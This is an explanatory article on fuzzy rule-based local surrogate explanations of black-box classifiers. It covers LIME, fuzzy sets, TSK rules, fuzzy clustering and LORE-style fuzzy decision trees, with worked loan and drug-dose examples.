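# Fuzzy rule-based local surrogate models, and whether linguistic rules make explanations more interpretable

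## What is a fuzzy rule-based local explanation?

A fuzzy rule-based local explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine learning model with IF-THEN rules whose conditions are words, such as "debt is high". Each word stands for a range of numbers with gradual edges, so debts can be high to different degrees. The model that made the decision is typically impossible to read directly, e.g. a neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees, so the rules come from a second, much simpler model trained to imitate it on cases close to the one being explained.

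Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old whose debt repayments take 40% of income. One explanation could list weights: debt counts 0.30 towards refusal, age 0.12, and years in the current job 0.05 against it. Another could be a rule with thresholds: IF age ≤ 34 AND debt > 35% THEN refuse. A fuzzy explanation might be: IF age is young AND debt is high THEN refuse.

The weights rank the features, but they don't show whether debt would matter as much if the applicant were 50. Rules express such combinations of features. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, a method that grows a small decision tree on cases near the applicant and takes the rule from the branch into which the applicant falls. These rules use thresholds, which are easy to check because any applicant knows whether 30 is below 34. Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations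 for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, objects that a cut such as "age ≤ 42.5" carries no information about uncertainty and creates an artificial jump at the boundary. That objection applies only if the output of the bank's model changes gradually with age. If the bank has hard-wired a cut-off at 34, a threshold describes the model more accurately than the word "young" does.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on who is asking for it. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, consider a customer whom a model has denied credit. The customer may want to know how similar but successful applicants differ, while a regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination. The regulator would presumably want to examine a rule that uses the word "young".

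### Surrogates and LIME

The bank's model is a black box, which means that one can send it inputs and collect its outputs, but its workings are hidden or too complex to follow. A surrogate is a second model that imitates the black box. It learns from the black box's outputs, not from what later happened to the borrowers, so if the bank's model wrongly turns down reliable customers, a surrogate that imitates it well will turn them down too.

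A global surrogate imitates the black box over all inputs. *Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing guarantees that such a simplification is faithful to the original. A local surrogate imitates the black box only near one case. Poyiadzi and colleagues reason that a simple model can stay close to a complicated one only if it has less to imitate. Locality therefore makes a faithful imitation more likely, but doesn't guarantee one. The result also may not apply to other people. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) observes that a feature that matters a great deal overall may have no effect near one applicant, and vice versa.

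Some explanation methods analyse a model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues built the best-known model-agnostic method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and most later local surrogates follow its outline.

LIME starts by making up cases around the refused application. For a text it drops random words, and for an image it greys out random patches. For a table of numbers, by Poyiadzi and colleagues' account, it draws values from a bell curve centred on the case. LIME then queries the black box on every made-up case, gives each case a weight that shrinks with distance from the applicant, and fits a linear model g to the answers by minimising a weighted squared error:

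L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the refused application, z is a made-up case, and z′ is the same case in a form a person can follow (for a text, a list of which words are present). The black box's output is f(z), the surrogate's is g(z′), D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a case at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a case at distance 2 has 0.02, so the same error counts about forty times as much on the nearer case.

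To keep the explanation short, LIME allows at most K features. It selects them with the Lasso, a regression that drives small weights to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of the selected features by least squares. The computation is fast. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could use 5,000 made-up cases to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

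An example from the LIME paper shows why it is useful to explain single predictions. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. LIME revealed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which could not have been seen from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

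The readable model need not be linear. Ribeiro and colleagues state the task more generally as choosing, from some family G of readable models, the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where Ω measures complexity. For a linear model Ω may be the number of features with non-zero weights, and for a decision tree the depth. One reason to try other families is their warning that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A set of fuzzy rules can fit non-linear behaviour, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Local Surrogate Models for Black-Box Model Explanation*, fit one to distance-weighted cases in much the same way as a linear model.

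### Fuzzy sets and linguistic terms

The mathematics behind such rules is half a century older than LIME. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, started from expressions like "the class of tall men", which people use easily even though no exact height qualifies a man for it. A fuzzy set assigns each man a membership degree from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary set only includes or excludes him. The function that assigns these degrees, called the membership function, fully defines the set. For the fuzzy set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.2 for 10 and 0.95 for 100, and described such a characterisation as "precise, albeit subjective".

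The arithmetic in a fuzzy rule is precise once the membership function is defined, but someone has to define it, and both facts matter for explanations.

A membership degree measures how well a word fits a value. If 30 is "young" to degree 0.75, the word fits that age fairly well. The degree looks like a probability but isn't one, because the bank knows the applicant's age exactly.

Triangles are a common shape for membership functions. Tekin defines one by the point a where it leaves zero, the peak b, and the point c where it returns to zero:

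μ(x) = max(0, min((x − a)/(b − a), (c − x)/(c − b)))

Fernández, Gámez and colleagues, in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, illustrate this with three terms for age. "Teen" peaks at 15, "young" at 25 and "adult" at 45. The triangle for "young" falls from 1 at age 25 to 0 at age 45, so at 30 its value is (45 − 30)/(45 − 25) = 0.75. "Adult" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range, so its value at 30 is (30 − 25)/(45 − 25) = 0.25. The value of "teen" at 30 is already 0.

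The degrees add up to 1, as they would at any other age between 15 and 45, because each triangle reaches zero exactly where its neighbour peaks. Such a division is called a strong fuzzy partition, or Ruspini partition. It is convenient for describing cases in words, because every value has a word that fits it and, with triangles, no value needs more than two. A feature and its terms together form a linguistic variable, which is a variable whose values are words. Zadeh developed this idea in the decade after the first paper.

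The peaks can come from people or from data. For a classifier of beer styles, Fernández and colleagues used terms that experts had already defined, including five for colour ("pale", "straw", "amber", "brown" and "black"). Tekin's method first spaces the peaks so that each term covers about the same number of cases, then shifts them towards the middle of the ranges in which the black box's prediction stays the same. This should help the surrogate imitate the black box, but the resulting term "high" may not match what a loan officer means by the word.

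Fuzzy terms don't have to be ordinary words. *Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) explains a system that assesses diabetic patients' risk of retinopathy, an eye disease. One of the system's features is HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, whose fuzzy terms have names like "8to9" and "More9". A patient with a value of 9 is "8to9" to degree 0.2 and "More9" to degree 0.8. Gradual edges and plain words are therefore separate properties, and either could be responsible for any benefit fuzzy explanations have.

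### From conditions to a decision

A rule usually has several conditions, and each holds to its own degree. If debt has two terms, "low" with its peak at 10% of income and "high" with its peak at 60%, then repayments of 40% are high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4. How well the applicant satisfies the rule "age is young AND debt is high" is called the rule's firing strength, and it is calculated by combining the 0.75 for age with the 0.6 for debt.

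Zadeh defines the intersection of two fuzzy sets using the minimum, here 0.6, as do Fernández and colleagues. Tekin uses the product, which would give 0.45. Only the weakest condition affects the minimum, whereas every imperfect condition lowers the product. Tekin prefers the product because it separates the rules more sharply. TU Delft's textbook *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* gives an argument for the minimum, which is that it ignores redundancy. For example, "young AND young" stays at 0.75 under the minimum but falls to 0.56 under the product.

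Three terms for age and two for debt give six possible combinations. The two rules about teens have a firing strength of zero for this applicant, which leaves four. Suppose the surrogate has learned the following:

| Rule | Strength by minimum | Strength by product |
|---|---|---|
| IF age is young AND debt is high THEN refuse | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| IF age is young AND debt is low THEN approve | 0.40 | 0.30 |
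| IF age is adult AND debt is high THEN approve | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| IF age is adult AND debt is low THEN approve | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In an ordinary decision tree, the applicant would end up on one branch, which would determine the output. Here four rules fire at once and disagree, so the surrogate needs a procedure for reaching one output. The simplest is to follow the strongest rule, which gives a refusal. Fernández and colleagues instead use a tree with an aggregated vote, which takes account of every rule that fires. If the vote simply adds the strengths in the table, approval wins by 0.90 to 0.60 with the minimum and by 0.55 to 0.45 with the product. A surrogate that adds strengths would therefore wrongly predict approval for the applicant whose refusal it is meant to explain.

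The rules also have weights based on how consistently they held in the training cases. Maaroof and colleagues take the minimum over a rule's conditions and multiply it by the rule's degree of support. They then keep the largest result for each class and choose the class with the higher one. For the patient with an HbA1c of 9, the rule "IF HbA1c is More9" contributes 0.757 to one of the two risk classes. Tekin multiplies each rule's firing strength by the square of the rule's confidence, then adds up the votes. A rule's confidence is the share of its total membership that belongs to its winning class.

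The choice of procedure also affects which rules an honest explanation should show. If the strongest rule decides the class, showing the reader only that rule is fair enough. But the strongest rule may be on the losing side when all the rules vote, as it is for the loan applicant. Fernández and colleagues therefore use a method that compares the total support for each class and may pick several rules to present.

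All the rules so far end in a class. They are similar to Mamdani rules, named after Ebrahim Mamdani, who applied fuzzy rules to the control of machinery in the 1970s. In a full Mamdani system, the consequent is a linguistic term with its own fuzzy set. TU Delft's example is a burner whose heating power depends on a flow rate, with rules such as IF flow is low THEN power is low, and IF flow is OK THEN power is high. A flow rate of 1 is low to degree 0.6 and OK to degree 0.4. The procedure cuts off the fuzzy set for "low power" at a height of 0.6 and the one for "high power" at 0.4, then combines them by taking the higher value at each point. If a single number is needed, it is the centre of gravity of the resulting shape, here about 44 watts.

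In 1985 Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno replaced the word in the consequent with a mathematical function, usually a linear one, according to IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model*. These are called Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rules, after the two of them and a later contributor. The first rule in the table might become "IF age is young AND debt is high THEN refusal score = 0.5 + 0.01 × debt". At a debt of 40%, that gives 0.9. If the formulas of the other three rules give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the system's output is the average of the four scores, weighted by firing strength. With firing strengths calculated by the product, this is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.565, a narrow refusal if the threshold is 0.5.

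*Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes a TSK system as a collection of local linear models, each active in its own fuzzy region. In this view, it resembles several LIME explanations joined together, with words to mark where each one applies. That makes TSK rules a natural choice for imitating a black box whose output is a probability. The drawback is that the reader gets a phrase in the IF part but an equation in the THEN part. *FRULER* (2015), which presents a method for learning TSK rules, describes them as less comprehensible in natural language than Mamdani rules, but still a good trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

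### Faithful, readable, understood

Arguments for fuzzy explanations often move quickly from the form of the rules to their effect on people. For example, *Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes fuzzy terms to make surrogate rules more comprehensible, arguing that these terms model knowledge "in a way similar to human cognition". An argument like this involves at least three claims, which need different evidence.

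The surrogate is a separate model from the black box, so its fidelity needs to be measured, as *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) insists. The usual measure for a classifier is the share of cases on which the two models agree. This measure is weaker than it sounds, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Poyiadzi and colleagues took one prediction by a random forest on the Adult dataset and explained it with both LIME and KernelSHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. The two explanations conflicted, and the user had no way to tell from them which to prefer.

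A faithful rule base may still be unreadable. Tekin measures comprehensibility by the number of rules and the average number of conditions in each, which requires no human participants. Size does affect comprehensibility. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* notes that decision trees, despite their reputation, are not always interpretable to users when they have many nodes. But comprehensibility also depends on the reader, which these counts don't capture. Ribeiro and colleagues expected machine learning practitioners to cope with small Bayesian networks (diagrams of how variables depend on one another) and laypeople to be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

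Only a test with people can show whether readers understand the model. Fernández and colleagues asked 26 participants, recruited through the mailing lists of fuzzy systems researchers, to judge whether a fuzzy tree had classified a beer correctly. A loan applicant has no training in fuzzy systems. If a bank's model approves people with high debts if they are adults, and "adult" peaks at age 45, a 30-year-old may be an adult only to degree 0.25. A 30-year-old applicant who is told only the rule would reasonably expect to be approved, and so could misunderstand the model even though the rule is short, uses familiar words and may match the black box perfectly.

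## How are fuzzy rules fitted around a single prediction?

Zhu and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*) keep most of LIME's method, but in the last step they fit a set of readable rules, rather than a single linear formula, to the distance-weighted cases.

The choice of points affects what the rules can show. A program that makes up loan applicants may produce a 20-year-old with 15 years in the current job, and the bank's model will score that applicant like any other. Using real neighbours avoids such cases. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic*, do this for a neural network that detects wear in a frigate's gas turbine. They take the cases nearest to a given set of sensor readings, collect the network's outputs for them, and fit a fuzzy decision tree. The neighbours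 are all plausible, but how close they are depends on how much data there is in that region.

Zhu and colleagues appear to use TSK rules, each with its own linear formula, and to fit them in two steps. Weighted fuzzy clustering finds the regions where the rules apply, and a regression then estimates each rule's parameters. The sequence of selecting, weighting and fitting is theirs, but the formulas below are the standard ones for clustering and TSK models. Their formulas may differ in details such as the distance measure.

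### Grouping the cases

In the loan example, someone had to decide where "young" and "adult" peak. Clustering instead finds regions from the data by grouping similar cases, and each group has a centre. In fuzzy clustering, every case belongs to every cluster to some degree, and its degrees of membership add up to 1.

The usual algorithm is fuzzy c-means. With the distance weights included, it minimises

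J = Σₖ Σᵢ π(zₖ) · uᵢₖᵐ · ‖zₖ − vᵢ‖²

Here zₖ is a case in the neighbourhood, π(zₖ) is its weight, vᵢ is the centre of cluster i, and uᵢₖ is the case's degree of membership in that cluster. The exponent m must be greater than 1 and is often 2. The closer it is to 1, the less the clusters overlap.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the centres and then repeats two updates until the centres stop moving:

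uᵢₖ = 1 / Σⱼ (‖zₖ − vᵢ‖² / ‖zₖ − vⱼ‖²)^(1/(m−1))

vᵢ = Σₖ π(zₖ) uᵢₖᵐ zₖ / Σₖ π(zₖ) uᵢₖᵐ

Suppose there are two clusters, m is 2, and a case lies at distance 1 from one centre and distance 2 from the other. The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the memberships are 0.8 and 0.2. The weight π cancels out of this calculation because it multiplies all of a case's distances equally, but it does affect the centres. Made-up applicants who closely resemble the real one pull the centres towards themselves, so the rules tend to concentrate near the case being explained.

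An older use of weighted clustering is to speed up work on large datasets, where one example can represent many similar ones. *Fuzzy c-Means Algorithms for Very Large Data* (Havens, Bezdek and colleagues, 2012) covers data that don't fit into a computer's working memory, a problem local surrogates rarely have.

Clustering has a different problem if the neighbourhood is synthetic. Cases drawn from a bell curve form a single cloud without any groups in it, and an algorithm that uses only their features will divide the cloud more or less arbitrarily. A common remedy is to treat the black box's output as an extra coordinate. Two applicants with similar finances but very different refusal scores are then far apart, and the clusters can follow changes in the black box's behaviour. *Explainable fuzzy cluster-based regression algorithm with gradient descent learning* presents a regression model that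 starts by dividing the joint space of inputs and outputs into clusters. The model has to predict the output for a new case, so it can't use that output to place the case in a cluster. The procedure in SBI's *Fuzzy Systems Identification*, from the University of Rostock, is to drop the output coordinate from the centres and calculate the memberships from the features alone, with the same formula as for uᵢₖ.

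### Fitting a formula to each cluster

Each cluster becomes one rule: IF the case belongs to cluster i THEN the output is aᵢ₀ + aᵢ · z. The surrogate's output is the sum of these formulas, weighted by membership:

g(z) = Σᵢ βᵢ(z) · (aᵢ₀ + aᵢ · z)

The memberships βᵢ(z) add up to 1. In the simplest version, each formula is a constant bᵢ. *Construction of Fuzzy Systems* (Núñez and Babuška) gives the output of such a model as Σ μᵢ(x)bᵢ / Σ μᵢ(x). The division changes the result only if the memberships μᵢ(x) don't add up to 1.

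Once the clusters are in place, only the coefficients are unknown, and weighted least squares finds them exactly. One way is to fit each rule separately, by choosing its coefficients to minimise

Σₖ π(zₖ) · βᵢ(zₖ) · (f(zₖ) − aᵢ₀ − aᵢ · zₖ)²

A made-up applicant counts heavily towards a rule only if they are both close to the real applicant and a strong member of the rule's cluster. The coefficients for rule i are (ZᵀWᵢZ)⁻¹ZᵀWᵢf. Each row of Z is a made-up applicant with a 1 in front for the constant, f lists the black box's outputs, and Wᵢ is a diagonal matrix of the combined weights π(zₖ)βᵢ(zₖ).

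The other way is to fit all the rules jointly by minimising Σₖ π(zₖ) · (f(zₖ) − g(zₖ))². This gives the surrogate the lowest overall error, but it constrains only the sum of the rules, so one rule can describe its own region badly if neighbouring rules offset its error. That may be acceptable in a model used only for prediction, but someone who wants an explanation will read the rules individually.

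With a single cluster, every membership is 1 and both methods minimise the same quantity:

Σₖ π(zₖ) · (f(zₖ) − a₀ − a · zₖ)²

This is LIME's loss for a linear surrogate. LIME also limits the number of features, which *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) expresses as a complexity penalty Ω that is zero for up to K features and infinite for more. A fuzzy surrogate with one rule is therefore LIME without the sparsity. Without sparsity, the reader has more coefficients to interpret. A fuzzy surrogate with ten features and three rules has 33, whereas LIME with K = 4 has five.

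Using more rules can't make the fit to the training neighbourhood worse than this linear fit. If the rules are fitted jointly, they could all use the same linear formula. If they are fitted separately, each rule fits its own weighted cases at least as well as that common formula does, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. A lower error than LIME on the cases used to fit both is therefore a result of the algebra, not evidence for the fuzzy surrogate. An informative comparison needs fresh cases from the same neighbourhood.

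Zhu and colleagues write that their model "could provide high estimation accuracy" and that experiments show it is useful. Their abstract includes no datasets, error figures or comparison with LIME. It also includes no test with people; they infer that the model is interpretable because it consists of readable rules.

### A black box with a peak

A small example shows when the extra rules help. Suppose a black box uses the dose of a drug, on a scale from 0 to 1, to predict a patient's chance of recovery. At doses of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, it returns 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the predicted chance is low when the dose is too small or too large. The patient received a dose of 0.5.

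The slope of a weighted linear fit is Σ π(x − x̄)(f − f̄) / Σ π(x − x̄)², where x̄ and f̄ are the weighted means. If the weights π are symmetric about 0.5, then x̄ is 0.5, and the contributions of doses below and above it cancel in pairs. Moving the dose from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the predicted chance of recovery from 0.9 to 0.1, but the slope is zero, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the dose is irrelevant.

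Narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't solve this. With LIME's weights, the fit is a flat line at 0.63 when σ = 0.2 and at 0.83 when σ = 0.1, so only its height gets closer to the correct 0.9. The problem is specific to patients at the peak. For a patient who received 0.35, a fit with σ = 0.1 correctly shows the chance rising by about 0.27 for each extra 0.1 of the drug.

Three triangular terms, "low", "medium" and "high", fit all five doses exactly when they peak at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and their rules have the constant outputs 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. A dose of 0.35 is low to degree 0.5 and medium to degree 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, the correct value. The table compares this fit with the alternatives when all five doses have equal weight.

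| Dose | Black box | Linear fit | Two terms | Three terms, joint fit | Three terms, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

Two terms with peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 do no better than LIME, so any gain is in the wording. Their output moves in a straight line from the value for "low" to the value for "high", so the best the rules can do is reproduce the linear fit with IF dose is low THEN 0.42 and IF dose is high THEN 0.42. Choosing the number of terms involves trade-offs, but there must be enough for the surrogate to change slope where the black box does.

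Two terms can express more than this if each rule has a linear formula instead of a constant. A joint fit then produces a parabola, which reaches 0.76 at the peak. With two features, two terms each are also enough to express an interaction, such as a bank's model penalising high debts only in young applicants.

Linear formulas bring a problem that the fit alone can't reveal. Suppose the three rules for the dose are:

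- IF dose is low THEN 0.1 + 2 × (dose − 0.2)
- IF dose is medium THEN 0.9 + 2 × (dose − 0.5)
- IF dose is high THEN 0.1 + 2 × (dose − 0.8)

These give the same output as the constants 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 at every dose from 0.2 to 0.8. The added parts cancel because, with triangular terms, the average of the peaks, weighted by their memberships, always equals the dose. Replacing each 2 with −2 doesn't change the output either. Both versions match the black box perfectly, but the first seems to show that more of the drug helps everywhere, and the second that it harms everywhere.

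Fitting the three rules separately removes this ambiguity. Their slopes are then about 2.7, 0 and −2.7, which sensibly describe a peak. Each rule is easier to read, but together they imitate the black box less accurately. At the patient's own dose, the surrogate predicts 0.7, whereas the black box returned 0.9.

Wu et al. give fuzzy rules a smaller role, in explaining black boxes that output a number. They choose the width of the neighbourhood, fit a line that has to pass through the explained case, select features with the Lasso, and then fit fuzzy rules to the line's errors. In the dose example, the line would be flat at 0.9, and the rules could be "IF dose is low THEN subtract 0.8", "IF dose is medium THEN subtract nothing" and "IF dose is high THEN subtract 0.8". The line gives the reader a simple explanation, and the rules show where it fails. Wu et al. report that the combination is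 more precise, and the method guarantees that at least the line matches the black box's prediction for the patient.

This accuracy does not require fuzzy sets. PL-LIME, proposed in *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates*, gives each feature a piecewise linear effect anchored at the explained case. For the patient at 0.5, it could fit a slope of 2.7 below the current dose and −2.7 above it, which is exact and arguably easier to use than three overlapping terms. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tests a spline surrogate, also without fuzzy sets, against local explainers such as LIME and LEMON. The spline surrogate reduced the root mean squared error by 32% on average over five datasets and several neighbourhood widths. When a fuzzy surrogate is more accurate than LIME, the most likely reason is that it is non-linear, so the argument for choosing fuzzy rules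 over these other methods has to be based on their linguistic terms.

### Giving clusters names

Clustering returns centres and memberships, not words, and the memberships don't follow the ordinary meanings of words, even for a single feature. With clusters centred on doses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and m = 2, the formula for uᵢₖ gives a dose of 0.5 a membership of 0 in the lowest cluster, but gives a dose of 0.65 a membership of 0.05. If that cluster is named "low", a dose of 0.65 counts as slightly more "low" than a dose of 0.5. Replacing the memberships with triangles that have the same peaks is easy, but it produces a different surrogate, whose formulas should be fitted again.

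The difficulty is more serious with several features. A cluster of loan applicants is a region in age, debt and every other feature at once. Its rule has the form "IF the applicant resembles this typical applicant", which may be a useful explanation but isn't a linguistic one. To get "IF age is young AND debt is high", one has to project the cluster onto each feature separately, which means keeping only its spread in age, then only its spread in debt.

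The projection loses information about how the features vary together. Fuzzy clustering algorithms such as Gustafson-Kessel and Gath-Geva allow clusters to be stretched, tilted ellipses, which suit features that rise together. For example, a bell-shaped cluster might be centred on age 35 and debt repayments of 35% of income, with typical spreads of 5 years and 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.9. A 40-year-old with repayments of 45% would belong to it to degree 0.59, but one with repayments of 25% would belong to a degree below 0.0001, because repayments in this cluster tend to rise with age.

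After projection there is one fuzzy set for age and one for debt, which we might call "middling" and "moderate". Both applicants are one typical spread from each peak, so each condition holds to degree 0.61 for both of them. With the product, the rule "IF age is middling AND debt is moderate" applies to both to degree 0.37, even though one of them barely belonged to the cluster. The rule's formula also comes from applicants whose debts rise with age, so it may be quite wrong for the 40-year-old with few debts. A further, usually smaller error comes from fitting a triangle or a bell curve to the projected memberships, which are a scatter of points.

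Abonyi, Babuska and Szeifert (2002), in *Modified Gath-Geva fuzzy clustering for identification of Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy models*, show that using linearly transformed inputs can preserve the clusters' division of the space, but warn that this may complicate matters. A rule's condition would then apply to a mixture such as 0.9 × age + 0.4 × debt, and no everyday word describes a high value of that mixture. Another option is to allow only upright clusters, which project cleanly, but covering a tilted group then takes several of them, so the explanation has more rules.

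The projected sets still need names. If the reader already has a vocabulary, linguistic approximation can replace each set with the closest predefined term. Suppose doctors use "low", "medium" and "high" for doses that peak at 0, 0.5 and 1. If these terms replace the sets in the three exact rules from the table, the output at a dose of 0.2 jumps from 0.1 to 0.42. Refitting the constants makes the surrogate exact again, but the first rule becomes "IF dose is low THEN the chance of recovery is −0.43". That number works in the weighted sum but makes no sense to a doctor as a chance of recovery. It is an extrapolation, because no patient in the neighbourhood had a dose of 0.

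Kalogeropoulos and colleagues avoid this clash by defining the words from the neighbourhood. They initially space the centres of their fuzzy sets evenly between each sensor's smallest and largest values among the neighbours. This guarantees data for every term, but the words then change meaning from one explanation to the next. In their example, the gas generator turns at 7,069 rpm in a case with a healthy compressor and at 7,123 rpm in one with a degraded compressor, a difference of less than 1%. Each case has its own neighbourhood and tree, so a speed that counts as "High" in one explanation might be "Medium" in the other. An engineer comparing the two would need the membership functions as well as the rules.

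Kalogeropoulos and colleagues print three rules for the healthy compressor. Two of them have the same condition, that the outlet temperature is low and the generator speed is medium, and the same conclusion, but one has a confidence of 0.77 and the other 0.56. This may be a misprint, but as printed, a reader can't tell which rule applies. The paper's headline accuracy of 99.24% measures how well the framework recognises the compressor's true state, so it doesn't help here. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues don't report how closely the tree's rules match the network, or any test with engineers.

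### FRWI

A method can also use fuzzy rules without showing them. *Interpretation of Model Agnostic Classifiers via Local Mental Images*, by Lima Filho, Guarisa and colleagues, introduced the Fuzzy Regression WiSARD Interpreter (FRWI) in 2020 to explain how a classifier labels an image. FRWI outputs a map that gives each pixel a degree of relevance.

FRWI keeps randomly chosen patches of the image, sets the rest to zero, and sends the result to the classifier. It then measures how much the classifier's output and the image have each changed. Fixed fuzzy rules turn these two changes into a score for the patches that remain. The patches are relevant if the change in output is low and irrelevant if it is high. The score is the degree of relevance minus the degree of irrelevance, or zero if that is negative. A WiSARD network, which learns by writing to memory cells and predicts by reading them,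 averages the scores over many altered images to produce the map.

The rules combine a low change in output with every degree of change in the image (low, middle or high), so the change in the image has very little influence on the score. Suppose the change in output is low to degree 0.8 and high to degree 0. The score is then 0.8 whether the change in the image is fully "low" or fully "high". It drops to 0.64 if the change in the image lies halfway between two terms, but only because of how OR is calculated. This is odd, because an image that has lost almost everything and still gets the same label is much stronger evidence that the remaining patches matter. LIME's distance weights would distinguish the two cases.

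Lima Filho and colleagues compared FRWI with LIME on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They explained three classifiers: a WiSARD model, a linear model and a random forest. They devised an Interpretation Capacity Score that combines how often the classifier's prediction stays the same given only the relevant pixels (p), how often it changes given only the other pixels (n), and the share of the image marked as relevant (c). The formula they print is (1 − c) · 2(p + n)/(pn). This can't be right, because the score rises as p and n fall. They presumably meant (1 − c) · 2pn/(p + n), which uses the harmonic mean of p and n.

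FRWI scored higher than LIME. Lima Filho and colleagues attribute this mainly to LIME marking most of the image as relevant, which lowers its score through the factor 1 − c. With the corrected formula, a map that covers 80% of the image can't score above 0.2. But LIME lets the user decide how many patches to show, so a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap. FRWI's map for the random forest also gave most of the image a high degree of relevance, and Lima Filho and colleagues suggest keeping only the highest degrees in such cases. They believe the higher scores also indicate better human understanding, but they didn't test this with people.

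## How do fuzzy decision trees explain a decision and what would change it?

A decision tree avoids the problem of naming clusters, because each branch tests one feature at a time. In a fuzzy decision tree, the tests use predefined terms, so a branch translates directly into a rule such as "IF age is young AND debt is high THEN refuse". The branches that end in approval provide counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have to be different for the applicant to get the loan.

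The best-documented local explainers that use fuzzy trees descend from LORE, which grows an ordinary tree with thresholds. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* builds the neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm. It starts with identical copies of the applicant, and in each of ten generations it keeps the fittest cases, swaps feature values between some of them and replaces other values at random. The fitness of a made-up case z is

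fitness(z) = I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here x is the applicant, f gives the black box's decision, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Each I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the black box refuses x, a made-up applicant at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if also refused and 0.9 if approved, while an exact copy of x scores 1. Another run gives the extra point to approvals instead. Each run supplies half of the neighbourhood, typically 500 cases, so the tree learns from both sides of the decision boundary, whereas LIME's random draws may contain hardly any approvals.

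The LORE paper illustrates the next step with a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who doesn't get a loan. The clerk's branch gives the factual rule, which explains the decision: IF age ≤ 25 AND job = clerk AND income ≤ 900 THEN deny. Four other branches end in approval. LORE counts how many conditions the clerk fails in each and keeps the branches with the lowest count. Two branches need only one change, either an income above 900 or a job in the category "other". The other two need two changes, such as an age above 25 and an income above 1,500, so LORE discards them. It then turns each rule it kept into a concrete case by moving the value just past the threshold, e.g. to an income slightly above 900.

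This count does not depend on whether anyone could make the change. In another of the paper's examples, a model rates a defendant as high risk, and the factual rule is that the defendant is 39 or younger, African-American and a repeat offender. The counterfactuals are being over 40 and being Native American. Defendants can't change their race, but a regulator looking for discrimination would want to see that counterfactual.

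### Searching for neighbours

Maaroof and colleagues developed a series of successors to LORE while working on a fuzzy system that a hospital in Reus, Spain, uses to assess the risk of diabetic retinopathy. They began with Guided-LORE, then extended it to C-LORE-F in 2021 and to Fuzzy-LORE in 2022. *Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* (2023) adapts the method to more than two classes.

| Method | How it finds neighbours | Surrogate |
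|---|---|---|
| LORE | Genetic algorithm | Ordinary tree |
| Guided-LORE | Uniform-cost search with fixed steps | Ordinary tree |
| C-LORE-F | Uniform-cost search with steps taken from the fuzzy sets and limits for each type of feature | Ordinary tree |
| Fuzzy-LORE | As in C-LORE-F | Fuzzy tree |
| Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE | The same search, run once for each class of interest | Fuzzy tree |

Uniform-cost search always continues from the case closest to its starting point. It generates new cases by moving one feature one step up or down, and sends each to the black box. The search can continue from a new case if the black box's decision stays the same, but if the decision changes, it has reached a boundary and goes no further in that direction. The number of steps is also limited. Another search starts from the closest known case with a different decision, to cover the other side of the boundary.

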